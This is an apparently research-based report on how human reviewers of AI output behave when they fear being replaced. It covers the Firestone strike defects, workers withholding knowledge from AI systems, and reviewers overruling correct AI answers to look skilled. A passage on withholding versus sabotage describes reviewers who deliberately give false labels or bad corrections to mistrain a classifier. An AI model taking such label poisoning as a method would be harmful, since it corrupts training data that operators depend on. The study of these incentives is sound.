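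Early in 1994, Firestone demanded that its union accept 12-hour shifts rotating between day and night, and 30 percent lower pay for new employees. The old contract expired in April, and the workers went on strike in July. Firestone hired replacements and later declared them permanent. By May 1995, when the union gave up the strike, the plant had 1,048 replacement workers and 371 permanent workers. The company took the strikers back gradually, without a contract, and the dispute did not end until December 1996.

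The recall and the lawsuits that followed made confidential company records public. Krueger and Mas used 2,597 claims for damage or injury, complaints made separately to the road safety regulator, and Firestone's own laboratory tests. They compared Decatur with two other plants that made the same size tire. The plant in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union. The one in Joliette, Quebec, also had a strike but didn't hire replacement workers, which Quebec law forbids.

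Four years after production, tires that Decatur made during the dispute were at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as tires from the other plants. After allowing for the age of the tires, the number produced, and any lasting difference between the plants, Krueger and Mas found that the dispute multiplied Decatur's claims by about 4.4. They estimate that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths.

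The month in which each tire was made helps to show what went wrong.

| Period at Decatur | Who made the tires | Shifts | Complaints, relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | Union workers, facing demands for concessions | 8 hours | High |
| Late 1994 to early 1995 | Mainly replacements, with managers and workers who had crossed the picket line | 12 hours, rotating | Fairly low |
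| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacements alongside returning strikers | 12 hours, rotating | Highest |

The use of untrained replacements doesn't explain the timing of the complaints, which were high before any replacements arrived and fairly low when they were doing much of the work. This is despite a retired Decatur worker's statement that it takes two years to become a good tire builder. Long shifts can't explain the first peak, because they had not yet started. They could have contributed to the second, since people who had worked rotating 12-hour shifts for months may have been exhausted by then. The 1996 settlement kept the long shifts but stopped the rotation, so the later fall in defects could reflect either less fatigue or the end of the dispute.

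Firestone ran tires in the laboratory at rising speeds until they burst, with the temperature, pressure and load fixed. In one typical comparison, the dispute reduced the distance that Decatur's tires lasted by about 17 miles. Because the temperature was fixed, this is evidence against the possibility that Decatur's tires looked worse because Ford's sales had shifted to hotter places, where treads are more likely to separate. However, nearly all of Decatur's results came from 1995 or later, so the tests mostly compare the dispute with the years after it.

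The tires' design was probably also at fault. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, found that some later tires from Wilson and Joliette showed failure trends similar to those of the recalled tires. A weak design could explain why all the plants had some failures, but not why Decatur had so many more during the dispute. It might also have made careless work at Decatur more dangerous.

Krueger and Mas conclude that the conflict was a major cause, possibly because of friction between replacements, returning strikers, supervisors and inspectors. According to the union, supervisors gave the returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines. If so, some of the second peak could have come from people doing unfamiliar work. Accounts also differ on when the strikers returned. The local union's former president said that most did not return until December 1996, but union press releases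 from that year show most of them back much earlier. The monthly output figures are also estimates. Krueger and Mas advise caution about applying the results elsewhere, because they could study this plant only after its tires had failed badly.

The first peak is more relevant to a reviewer who has heard about an automation plan, because experienced people were still doing their usual jobs. Firestone had not yet replaced anyone, but it had made demands that many workers resented. During the second peak, returning strikers were working beside people who had broken their strike. This may look more like AI review, in which people work next to their replacement every day, but reviewers have no such history with software. Their anger is more likely to be with the managers who bought it.

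### Why worse reviewing would be hard to notice

The bakery chain could see a loss of sales in the same month, but a reviewer who starts skimming can look more productive. Suppose a reviewer normally checks 1,000 outputs a week, of which 50 are wrong, and catches 40 of the errors. After hearing about the company's automation plans, the reviewer checks 1,150 a week but catches only 60 percent of the errors. Missed errors rise from 10 to about 23, while the company records a 15 percent gain in productivity. By the measure used for Hansson's factories, this gain would count as a closedown effect.

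A real improvement is also possible. Experienced reviewers who no longer have to follow a rigid procedure might spend less time on safe cases and more on doubtful ones. They could then catch more errors while reviewing more outputs. This is more plausible for engineers and doctors, who already have some control over how they check, than for raters who must follow fixed instructions.

Firestone's tire defects eventually killed people, but they stayed hidden at first. By 2000, tread separation had led customers to return about one in every 400 tires that Decatur made in 1995. That is a terrible rate for a tire, but an inspection of a few dozen new ones would probably have found nothing wrong. Claims were most common when tires were about five years old. Missed errors in AI output can take just as long to surface, and some never will. A bad answer from a model may never be traced back to a rater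 who approved something similar a year earlier.

When errors are found, it may be hard to tell whose work got worse. Each faulty tire that reached a driver had got past both its builder and an inspector. Krueger and Mas suggest that Decatur may have become less vigilant about finding and scrapping bad tires in the second half of 1995, and they cite a news report that production quotas made thorough inspection almost impossible. The claims data can't separate worse building from worse inspection. Similarly, a rise in complaints about an AI product could mean that the model is making more mistakes or that reviewers are missing more.

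Testing helps only if the test is hard enough. In Firestone's laboratory, the Decatur tires burst sooner than the others, but they all met the standard for their speed rating. A company that tested its reviewers only on obvious errors could be similarly reassured.

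## Withholding knowledge from a replacement

When a reviewer corrects an AI's answer, the correction improves that answer and may also help the employer improve the AI. If the improved AI needs less reviewing, the reviewer has helped to shorten their own employment. The reviewer can therefore check every output carefully and still have a reason to withhold the explanation or example that would teach the system most.

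Some AI raters say they are training their own replacements, but researchers have barely studied whether reviewers hold back knowledge as a result. Most of the evidence concerns factory workers, software developers who had to teach colleagues abroad, and office workers who hide knowledge from each other.

### How a correction outlives the task

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can reuse a single correction. A customer-support worker replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with one that grants a customer an exception for hardship. The system logs both replies. A quality team turns the worker's reply into a model answer that the AI can look up in similar cases. Engineers can also use the pair of replies to train an adapter, a small add-on that changes how the AI behaves. The company can then build the adapter into the next version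 of the assistant, which may still be in use after the worker has left.

The employer can delete a stored model answer if it has kept track of the copies. But once training has changed the model, nobody can reliably find and remove what one worker contributed. A reviewer therefore can't take back a correction if the employer later breaks a promise about how it would use the correction.

Reviewers may not be able to withhold much. As Ekelhart and colleagues point out, a worker's repeated decisions to accept or reject outputs reveal their judgment even if they never explain it. A reviewer who wanted to hide that judgment would have to make wrong decisions. They can withhold anything beyond the decision without doing the job badly, such as the reason for it, a better answer, or a warning about exceptions. Meta records its employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents, which leaves those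 employees even less to withhold.

Whether a reviewer gains by withholding corrections depends on how much one person's corrections speed up the replacement. Suppose a job is worth $1,000 a month more to a reviewer than the best alternative. If 1,000 corrections from a single expert bring replacement forward by a month, each correction costs the expert $1. If 1,000 raters train a model together and it takes a million corrections to bring their replacement forward by a month, each correction costs the rater who makes it a tenth of a cent and the raters as a group $1. A bonus of one cent per correction would then be enough to persuade every rater to contribute, even though the group would lose 99 cents on each correction.

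The raters could therefore protect their jobs only by acting together. Collective ownership of their data might encourage them to share what they know. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Cullen and colleagues that models this effect among workers.

### The ratchet effect

Economists studied a similar problem in factories long before AI. Suppose a worker earns $1 for each part and makes 100 parts a day, then discovers a technique that would allow 150. If the company responds by cutting the rate to 67 cents, the worker will make 150 parts for about the same $100. The worker would have been better off keeping the technique secret and making the usual 100 parts with less effort. The ratchet effect is workers' tendency to hide what they can do when revealing it would worsen their future terms. Replacement is an extreme case, because it cuts the worker's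 pay to nothing.

Carmichael and MacLeod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, observe that firms always seem to cut piece rates when workers start to earn too much, and that workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves. They show that this outcome is inevitable in a competitive environment, but that in some less competitive settings firms can use piece rates to get workers to cooperate. They find support for this in the nineteenth-century English cotton-spinning industry and in the Lincoln Electric Company in the United States.

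According to *When Piece Rates Work*, workers and firms in the Lancashire cotton industry negotiated lists that fixed standard rates of pay. Because firms did not cut the rates when output rose, workers shared in the gains from new techniques and did not hold back effort. Both sides had reasons to keep competition from undermining the lists, and local community standards enforced the lists. A single employer's promise not to cut the rate would have been easier to break.

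One experiment seems to contradict the idea that competition makes the problem worse. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that workers held back substantially when the labor market had no competition but hardly at all when it did, whether market conditions favored firms or workers.

The two results may differ because the workers had different things to hide. People can take their ability to another employer, so they lose less by revealing it if other employers will pay for it. They can't do the same with a technique, because the old employer can keep using it after they leave. A correction to an AI is more like a technique, so a reviewer with other job offers might be willing to show skill at finding errors but still hesitate to write down how to find them.

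### Training an AI copy of oneself

*Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models a worker who can train an "AI twin", a system that learns to imitate how that worker does the job. Training can include providing examples, annotating decisions and rating the system's outputs. The worker decides how much to train it. The company sees how much that is, then either uses the AI alone or offers the worker a payment for a good result.

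Let π₁ be the chance of a good result when the worker makes an effort alongside the AI, and π₀ the chance when the worker leaves everything to the AI. Effort costs the worker c. The company can't see effort, so its payment for a good result has to make effort worthwhile. The smallest payment that does so is

c/(π₁ − π₀)

After subtracting the cost of effort, the worker expects to gain

π₀c/(π₁ − π₀)

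The table applies these formulas to hypothetical numbers. The last column shows how much more a good result must be worth than a bad one for the company to prefer keeping the worker over using the AI alone.

| What training does | π₁ | π₀ | c | Payment for a good result | Worker's expected gain | Company keeps the worker if a good result is worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 5.0 more |
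| Mainly improves the AI alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 10.0 more |
| Same, but also makes the work much easier | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 4.0 more |
| Mainly improves the worker and AI together | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 3.8 more |

The worker gains most from training that mainly improves how the AI performs without help. The better the AI does on its own, the more tempting it is for the worker to let it do everything, so the company has to pay more for real effort. This is similar to incentive collapse, except that here the worker benefits. But the company may decide that a person is no longer worth the money. If a good result is worth 8 more than a bad one, the company would dismiss the worker in the case shown in the second row, so a worker who looks ahead would stop training the AI before that point. If it is worth 20 more, the worker can train the AI fully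 and keep the job.

In the third row, training also cuts the cost of effort by 60 percent, and the worker ends up worse off than with no training because easier work pays less. A worker who anticipates this will refuse to give the AI the training that would most reduce their own workload.

Wu and Sundararajan relate these cases to two features of a task. A task is easy to verify if someone without the worker's expertise can judge the AI's output, and easy to edit if the worker can readily improve that output. In the model, a manager who can judge the AI's output can also use it without the worker, so training on easily verified tasks mainly improves what the AI can do alone. When a task is easy to edit, training greatly reduces the worker's effort.

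Wu and Sundararajan predict that workers will be most willing to train an AI for tasks that are easy to verify but hard to edit, such as software maintenance. The exception is low-stakes work of this kind, such as background art, where the risk of replacement deters them. When a task is hard to verify, the model predicts that workers won't train the AI at all. Wu and Sundararajan's examples of such tasks include financial modeling, mathematical proofs and the development of new software features.

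One of their examples fits this poorly. They suggest that an investment banking analyst will be more willing to improve an AI if the bank still needs the analyst to vouch for its financial models. That sounds plausible, but if only the analyst can vouch for the models, the task is hard to verify, so the analyst should not train the AI.

For AI review, the model's prediction depends on the job. A doctor can easily edit an AI's draft reply to a patient, while a hospital manager may not be able to tell whether the reply is right. The model implies that the doctor has little reason to teach the AI, though concern for their reputation may still lead them to check each draft carefully.

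The model also covers workers who don't look ahead. If the company has already set their pay, more training either improves their chance of earning it or makes the work easier, so they train the AI as much as they can. They may then lose their jobs to it. They fare better if the AI gets worse without fresh training, because the company then has a reason to keep them.

Wu and Sundararajan present no data on how workers behave. They also assume that training the AI costs the worker nothing and that one worker's choices determine how good it becomes. The second assumption fits a specialist with a personalized assistant much better than it fits one rater among thousands.

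### Teaching colleagues abroad

The closest precedent for training an AI replacement is probably IT offshoring, in which companies move software work to cheaper countries and ask their existing staff to teach the people who will do it. *Knowledge transfer in IT offshoring relationships* (Zimmermann and Ravishankar, 2014) studied a German electronics company that was rapidly moving work to its subsidiary in India. Zimmermann, who had once worked for the company, interviewed 30 of its German staff who developed software and hardware for car engines and safety systems. Most of them led groups, teams or projects.

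Some of the Germans taught as little as possible. They treated their Indian colleagues as outside suppliers who had to deliver a result without much help. Others refused to answer questions they considered unnecessary, or kept back tasks that would take too long to explain.

Fear for their jobs was only one reason employees withheld knowledge. Teaching added to their workload, and one team leader recalled spending three times longer explaining a task than doing it would have taken. Some doubted that the Indian teams could learn the work. Others saw no point in starting again after people they had trained soon left.

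People feared for their jobs mainly in the department that made engine control units. Its products were mature, so few interesting new tasks replaced those that went to India. The fears were strongest where managers had not explained what work would stay in Germany. In the safety department, which had plenty of new work, people saw offshoring as a chance to hand over routine tasks and did not feel that teaching threatened their jobs.

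Zimmermann and Ravishankar report that German developers who had met their Indian colleagues put more effort into helping them, even when they still feared being replaced. One group leader explained that people could then see themselves in a colleague who was struggling. An AI is unlikely to get the same sympathy, so reviewers might withhold more knowledge from it than these developers did from their colleagues.

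The Germans also left out some knowledge unintentionally. Their written specifications often lacked background information because everyone around them already knew it. Sometimes the Indian team followed a specification exactly and the software was still faulty. Reviewers could make the same mistake when they correct an AI, so an incomplete explanation does not prove that a reviewer is hiding something.

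*A Systems Perspective on Offshoring Strategy and Motivational Drivers* reports a later study with 62 interviews, including 36 with staff in India. It covers what appears to be the same German electronics company and a professional services company that was moving British tax work to Bangalore. The main question was why some teams handed over advanced tasks while others kept them.

In the corporate tax department, which was growing slowly in much of Britain, one interviewee described "passive resistance" from people who believed that each job in India meant one fewer at home. Another complained that the firm had only ever taken work away, without saying what would replace it. Offshoring went significantly better in London, where clients provided more work than the staff could do. An interviewee said this was largely because nobody there was worried about their job. But the London staff also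 needed the help, so their workload could also explain the difference.

Holding work back could also make the replacements look incapable. When the Indian staff did not get challenging tasks, some lost interest or left, and those who remained had less chance to gain experience. Their performance then gave the British and German staff another reason not to trust them with difficult work. An AI won't get bored and leave, but if reviewers withhold the corrections it needs, it may keep making mistakes that make the reviewers seem indispensable.

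Both studies consist of people's accounts of what they and their colleagues did. The researchers did not measure how much knowledge anyone withheld, so we can't tell how common withholding was or how much of it came from fear.

*Outsourcing March 2006* (Alter, 2006) reported a survey by the trade magazine CIO Insight in which 45 percent of respondents said that fear of losing jobs to outsourcing had disrupted their IT organizations, up from 39 percent a year earlier. Disruption could mean anything from low morale to project delays, so the figure does not estimate how many people withheld knowledge.

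Alter also describes a case at the American retailer Chase-Pitkin, which hired outside developers around 2004 to help build an order-entry system. When the developers asked which files held certain data, the company's IT staff gave partial answers or none, because they feared losing their jobs once the system was ready. Tensions eased when the staff learned that they would run the system themselves and be trained in its programming language. This is one executive's recollection, but it fits the interviews in Germany and Britain, where people were more willing to teach if they expected to have work afterwards.

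### Do people who fear AI hide more knowledge?

Researchers define knowledge hiding as deliberately withholding knowledge that someone at work has asked for. People may evade the request (for example, by promising to help later), pretend not to know, or give a reason for refusing, such as confidentiality. Several recent studies in China have linked knowledge hiding either to job insecurity among people who work with AI or to AI awareness, the belief that AI may take one's job or harm one's career.

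*When robot knocks, knowledge locks* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed employees in various industries. *From Synergy to Strain* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people at information technology, finance and manufacturing companies that used AI. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* (Liu, Gao and Yu, 2026) surveyed knowledge workers in a business zone in Shanghai.

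| Study | Sample and design | Correlation with knowledge hiding | Share of variation in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Lin and colleagues | 311 employees, two surveys two weeks apart | 0.40 (AI awareness) | 16% |
| Li and colleagues | 348 employees, three surveys in one month | 0.30 (job insecurity) | 9% |
| Liu, Gao and Yu | 428 employees, three surveys two weeks apart | 0.22 (job insecurity) | 5% |

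All three correlations are stronger than the average of −0.14 between job insecurity and task performance in the meta-analysis by Sverke and colleagues. People who feel threatened may hide knowledge more readily than they neglect their main duties, since managers are less likely to notice it. But all three studies rely entirely on self-reports, which can overstate such links even when researchers spread the questions over several surveys. The meta-analysis included supervisors' ratings. None of the three studies tested the effect of changing people's level of fear.

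The largest correlation, from the survey by Liu, Lin and colleagues, should be read with extra caution. Participants' average knowledge-hiding score was 3.60 out of 5, so the typical employee leaned towards admitting to hiding knowledge. The scale includes agreeing to help and then giving incorrect information. Either these workplaces were unusually dishonest, or many participants agreed with statements without much thought.

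Li and colleagues estimated how much working with AI might increase knowledge hiding by making people feel insecure about their jobs. This indirect effect was only 0.06 points on the five-point scale for each additional point of collaboration with AI. They also report an effect of 0.28 among people with little trust in AI and 0.13 among those with high trust, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because the overall effect should not normally be smaller than the effects at both low and high trust.

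The Shanghai survey by Liu, Gao and Yu suggests that using AI can encourage knowledge sharing as well as hiding. People who used generative AI more reported more sharing (standardized effect 0.34) but only slightly more hiding (0.10). However, the sample question for sharing was about whether colleagues in the team share their expertise, while the one for hiding was about the respondent's own reluctance. People may describe their team more or less generously than themselves.

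These surveys mainly measure whether people hide knowledge from colleagues, not from an AI. The Shanghai survey included a more relevant question, about whether people were reluctant to turn their personal knowledge into "organizational knowledge". The question doesn't mention AI, but it would apply to a reviewer who avoids writing explanations for a training database.

### Refusing to share with an AI

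Song and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence, because participants had to decide whether an AI could use material from their own work. The researchers recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management, and gave each a simulated task from their occupation. A sales professional, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could authorize.

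Participants produced a result, explained their reasoning and talked to simulated coworkers. A language model then condensed this material into a "skill" (a set of reusable instructions), which participants could correct. Finally, they decided whether to let an organization store the material for reuse. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to share with either AI systems or human professionals.

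Participants were less willing to share knowledge with AI than with people. Those in the AI group expected to lose more influence and control, and some mentioned worries about being replaced, while those in the human group more often mentioned helping others. Participants also expected credit and continued control over their material to make them more willing to share, especially with AI.

Participants made a real decision instead of reporting past behavior, and random assignment makes it likely that the recipient caused the difference. But the sample was small, and besides replacement, participants worried that an AI would misunderstand the context or reveal sensitive information. Those who agreed to share with the AI released conversations less often than their results or reasoning. The job was also simulated, so the AI could not have taken it from them.

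The participants could also refuse, which many reviewers can't do because the company logs their corrections automatically. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who would have refused openly would instead give shorter explanations, or decide that resistance is pointless and carry on as before.

### Withholding and sabotage

Withholding means leaving a system without knowledge it could have had, while sabotage means deliberately making it worse, for example by marking a correct answer as wrong or writing a bad correction. A moderator who removes a hateful post without explaining the slang in it is withholding, but labeling the post harmless to mistrain the classifier would be sabotage.

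Withholding an explanation is less risky for a reviewer than giving a false label, because nobody can easily prove that the reviewer had more to say. A false label makes the current output worse, and an employer who already knows the right answer can catch it. One reviewer's sabotage would also do little to save the job, so a reviewer who does it anyway is more likely to be acting out of anger than calculation.

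Some evidence suggests that people withhold knowledge when they fear replacement. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, participants refused to share knowledge with an AI. Developers in Germany said that job fears made their colleagues less willing to teach, and the staff at Chase-Pitkin gave incomplete answers. Only the experiment involved an AI, and its participants refused openly.

There is much less evidence of sabotage. A project section leader at the German company described noticing that an Indian colleague had misunderstood something and saying nothing. The colleague would then make no progress, and the German could do the work and argue that offshoring had failed. This goes beyond ordinary withholding because the aim was to make someone fail. But Zimmermann and Ravishankar found only a few such cases and attribute them to frustration with the workload, not to fear of losing jobs.

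Fear plays a larger part in Metiu's 2006 research. *A Systems Perspective on Offshoring Strategy and Motivational Drivers* reports Metiu's finding that worries about losing tasks and jobs could lead staff to sabotage an offshore unit's chances of doing advanced work. The potential replacements there were people, and their success depended on the existing staff's cooperation. None of these studies counted how often reviewers deliberately gave an AI false labels or bad corrections.

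## Overruling the AI to prove one's worth

A reviewer who approves everything an AI produces may look unnecessary, so one who fears replacement has a reason to reject a correct output now and then, even if they don't want the AI to fail. They may not have to lie, since they will usually have a slight doubt about some output.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows that rational people would overrule an AI to prove their worth, even when they know that it is probably right.

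### Why following the AI can look bad

In Weitzner's model, a worker has to say which of two equally likely answers is correct, roughly as a moderator decides whether a post breaks the rules. The worker forms a private opinion and also sees an algorithm's answer. The employer sees the algorithm's answer and the worker's final one, and later learns which was correct.

Half of all workers are highly skilled, and only the workers themselves know whether they are. Highly skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and low-skilled workers are less accurate. Workers want the employer to think they are highly skilled, perhaps because their next wage depends on it.

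Without an algorithm, workers report their honest opinions, because being right is the only way to look skilled. Once an algorithm is introduced, decisions would be most accurate if low-skill workers followed it and high-skill workers trusted themselves. But then contradicting the algorithm would prove that a worker was highly skilled, so low-skill workers would start contradicting it too, and the arrangement would break down.

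The numbers below are an illustration, not Weitzner's own. Suppose high-skill reviewers are right 90 percent of the time, the AI 80 percent and low-skill reviewers 60 percent. When a low-skill reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 73 percent of cases:

(0.8 × 0.4)/(0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

If the employer expected low-skill reviewers always to follow the AI, it would be certain that a reviewer who overruled the AI was highly skilled. It would put the chance of high skill at 37 percent, on average, for a reviewer who followed the AI, so overruling would be better for a reviewer's reputation. But if low-skill reviewers overruled the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would often be proved wrong. The employer's estimate would then average 31 percent for reviewers who overruled the AI and 49 percent for those who followed it, so following would be better.

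The balance lies in between, where low-skill reviewers overrule the AI in about 55 percent of disagreements. The employer then reasons as follows.

| What the employer sees | Chance that the reviewer is highly skilled |
|---|---|
| Reviewer overruled the AI and was right | 73% |
| Reviewer overruled the AI and was wrong | 31% |
| Reviewer agreed with the AI, which was right | 54% |
| Reviewer agreed with the AI, which was wrong | 13% |

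A low-skill reviewer who disagrees with the AI can now expect about 43 percent on average from either choice. Because anyone can agree with the AI, doing so when it is correct barely raises the employer's initial 50 percent.

The next table shows what this does to 1,000 outputs, of which the AI gets 200 wrong.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 200) | Correct outputs rejected (of 800) | Final accuracy |
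|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill, always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Low-skill, overrules to look skilled | 66 | 177 | 69% |
| High-skill | 180 | 80 | 90% |

With equal numbers of high- and low-skill reviewers, overall accuracy is 79.5 percent, compared with 85 percent if everyone used the AI efficiently. By trying to look indispensable, the low-skill reviewers bring the team's accuracy slightly below the 80 percent that the AI would score alone. Weitzner gives an example in which a team does worse than the AI alone even though the AI is right only 60 percent of the time.

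A more accurate AI reduces the problem because reviewers who contradict it are more likely to be visibly wrong. If the AI in the illustration were right only 70 percent of the time, low-skill reviewers would overrule it in about 78 percent of disagreements instead of 55 percent.

Weitzner notes that the model requires decisions to be important and fairly infrequent, since an employer who sees many results will soon learn who is good. The model therefore fits a financial analyst better than a rater who scores hundreds of answers a week, although a rater's employer may never learn the right answers. It also requires some reviewers to be better than the AI. If everyone knew that none were, overruling the AI would no longer be a sign of skill.

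A reviewer's incentive to overrule the AI also depends on the kind of job threat. Reviewers have the most to gain from looking skilled when the company plans to replace its weakest performers first. Those who will lose their jobs regardless of performance have only their next employer to impress. Weitzner points out that a guaranteed long-term wage, unrelated to performance, would remove this incentive.

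Reviewers may also reject outputs to avoid being judged. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) models advisers who choose between a safe recommendation and a risky one. Safe advice produces no evidence about the adviser's ability, so advisers who worry about their careers hold back some risky recommendations that would have been worth making. For a reviewer, rejecting a draft is often the safe choice, because if the draft never goes out, nobody discovers that it was fine.

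But agreeing with the AI is sometimes safer, because the reviewer can then share the blame for a mistake. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites Albright's finding that algorithmic recommendations of leniency influenced bail judges even when the information about risk was the same. Albright attributes this to judges being able to place some of the blame on the recommendation if a lenient decision went wrong. Fear for their reputation can therefore lead reviewers to approve too often as well as reject too often.

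### Workers who knew that someone was watching

In July 2025, the economist David Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to label 50 blurred pictures each (*Barriers to AI Adoption*, 2025). All had experience in data annotation or similar work. For each picture, they chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", and then saw an AI's suggestion. If it differed from their answer, they could keep their answer or switch. Almog told them, accurately, that the AI was right 85 percent of the time.

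The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and 30 percent of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. A human resources specialist would score the workers to help decide who came back. Almog told a randomly chosen third of them that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew the specialist was instructed to pick the people likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

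| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Over 50 pictures, the workers whose reliance was visible switched about two fewer times and made between one and two more mistakes. The statistical evidence for both differences is strong. It is weaker for the extra two seconds, which didn't make people's first answers more accurate.

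Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible also did not become better at choosing when to reject its advice. Almog simulated what would have happened if workers whose reliance was private had rejected a random 14 percent of the suggestions they accepted. The AI's help would then have raised their accuracy by 20.4 percentage points instead of 23.8. The gain in the groups with visible reliance was almost the same, at 20.3 points.

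This is worse than we would expect if people had simply changed their threshold for rejecting suggestions. Those who wanted to look more independent could have given up only the suggestions they doubted most, which would have done little harm. The estimates show no sign of such selectivity, though they are not precise enough to rule out some.

Almog's results partly fit Weitzner's explanation. Almog asked the workers whether they would like their public feedback to emphasize effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. Confidence was chosen by 12 percent of workers when the feedback would not show how much they had relied on the AI, and by 26 percent when they expected it to show whether they had relied on the AI more than average. Confidence also matters in Weitzner's model, where high-skill workers overrule the algorithm because they have good reason to be confident.

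Their fear of being marked down was also realistic. Almog later asked 93 of the returning workers to score other workers' profiles and offered them more pay for favoring people who went on to be accurate. They still took off about as many points for three extra switches to the AI's answer as for one wrong answer. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, describes research with a similar finding: using generative AI often makes workers look less competent and diligent.

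Other results fit the model less well. No worker was more accurate than the AI when working alone, so overruling it was weak evidence of superior skill. Almog also told some workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform. If they were only trying to prove their quality, this should have made them rely on the AI more, but they relied on it as little as the others whose reliance was visible. Some said the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations.

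Embarrassment may be part of the answer. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 online participants did a similar task and then joined a short video call to hear whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew beforehand that the researcher would also discuss how much they had used the AI. Nothing else depended on the call, and they would probably never meet the researcher again. Still, this half switched to the AI's answer in about 39.5 percent of rounds, compared with 44 percent for the other half, and they were less accurate (78.2 percent compared with 80.9 percent).

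The effect in that experiment came almost entirely from participants who were not white. The larger Upwork experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups, so the difference in the smaller one may have been due to chance.

Neither experiment tested the threat of being replaced by AI. The Upwork workers could win another job by impressing the specialist, but they were not at risk of losing their current job to the AI. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats fear for one's value and status at work as separate from job insecurity. A reviewer who fears replacement may feel both, and might overrule the AI more than Almog's participants did. But one who expects their employer to admire people who work well with AI could overrule it less.

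### When an AI scores the reviewer

Employers increasingly use AI to evaluate their staff, so a reviewer may have to impress an AI instead of a manager. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 photographs. They earned an extra dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30 percent for being interesting, effortful and accurate. Half knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the rest knew that a human would.

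The workers with an AI judge wrote longer captions in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters in 94 seconds for those with a human judge. They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, compared with 10 percent for the other group, which suggests that more of them were getting help from tools such as ChatGPT.

Whether their work was worse depends on the measure. ChatGPT and human graders both scored every caption. ChatGPT gave lower scores to the captions written for an AI judge, but the human graders gave them slightly higher ones, mainly because they liked longer captions. Among captions of the same length, both gave higher scores to those written for a human judge, by 12 to 21 percent of a standard deviation. This comparison is less secure than the finding about length because the type of judge changed how much people wrote, so captions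 of equal length may come from different kinds of people in the two groups.

A reviewer scored by an AI might likewise write longer comments and raise more objections without reading more carefully. A reviewer who pastes in another AI's opinion provides hardly any human check.

Other people may try less. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026), 1,491 volunteers wrote fundraising messages for a charity that fights hunger. Those who cared less about the cause spent 12 to 14 percent less time writing if they knew that an AI would judge the message, but those who cared more did not. Paying for quality did not remove the effect, which seemed to come mostly from doubts that an AI could recognize a good message.

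Reviewers may have better grounds for such doubts. If the AI that scores them makes the same mistakes as the AI they are checking, it will count a correct objection as an error. Reviewers would then be sensible to object less, rather than show off by objecting more. An AI that scores too generously could also fail to discourage needless objections. Rilke and Sliwka, whose research appears in IZA@LISER Network's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), found that language models, like people, are too lenient in subjective evaluations, but do much better when they have objective data. To score reviewers with such data, an employer would need a set of outputs whose correct answers it already knows.

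Professional tennis shows how people respond when a machine can overturn their decisions. From 2006, players could challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system check it in front of the crowd. Almog and colleagues compared officials' original calls before and after this change. After it, officials wrongly called "in" 8.6 percentage points more often for balls that landed up to 20 millimeters outside the line, and wrongly called "out" 4.1 percentage points less often for balls just inside it. Overall accuracy did not get worse.

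The likely reason is that an "out" call stops play. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point, and the players may argue. Officials seem to have preferred the mistake that was less awkward to correct. The evidence is observational, and the shift is smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only tournaments observed both before and after the change. But the evidence suggests that an employer who checks only what reviewers approve will encourage them to reject too much.

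The caption and fundraising experiments varied who judged the work, and the introduction of Hawk-Eye changed what happened to mistakes. None of these studies varied whether people expected a machine to take their jobs.

### What needless flags cost

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs containing 50 errors, the baseline reviewer caught 40 errors and wrongly flagged 95 correct outputs. The reviewer who flagged more readily caught 45 and wrongly flagged 190, which is 19 more mistaken flags for each additional error caught. That ratio depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, even if the reviewer behaves the same way.

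| Share of outputs that are wrong | Extra errors caught per 1,000 | Extra needless flags per 1,000 | Needless flags per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 99.9 | 999 |

The most obvious problem is delay, because patients wait for replies that were ready to send. If a senior colleague needs ten minutes to deal with each flag, the more suspicious reviewer creates 39 hours of work from 1,000 outputs, compared with 22.5 hours for the baseline reviewer.

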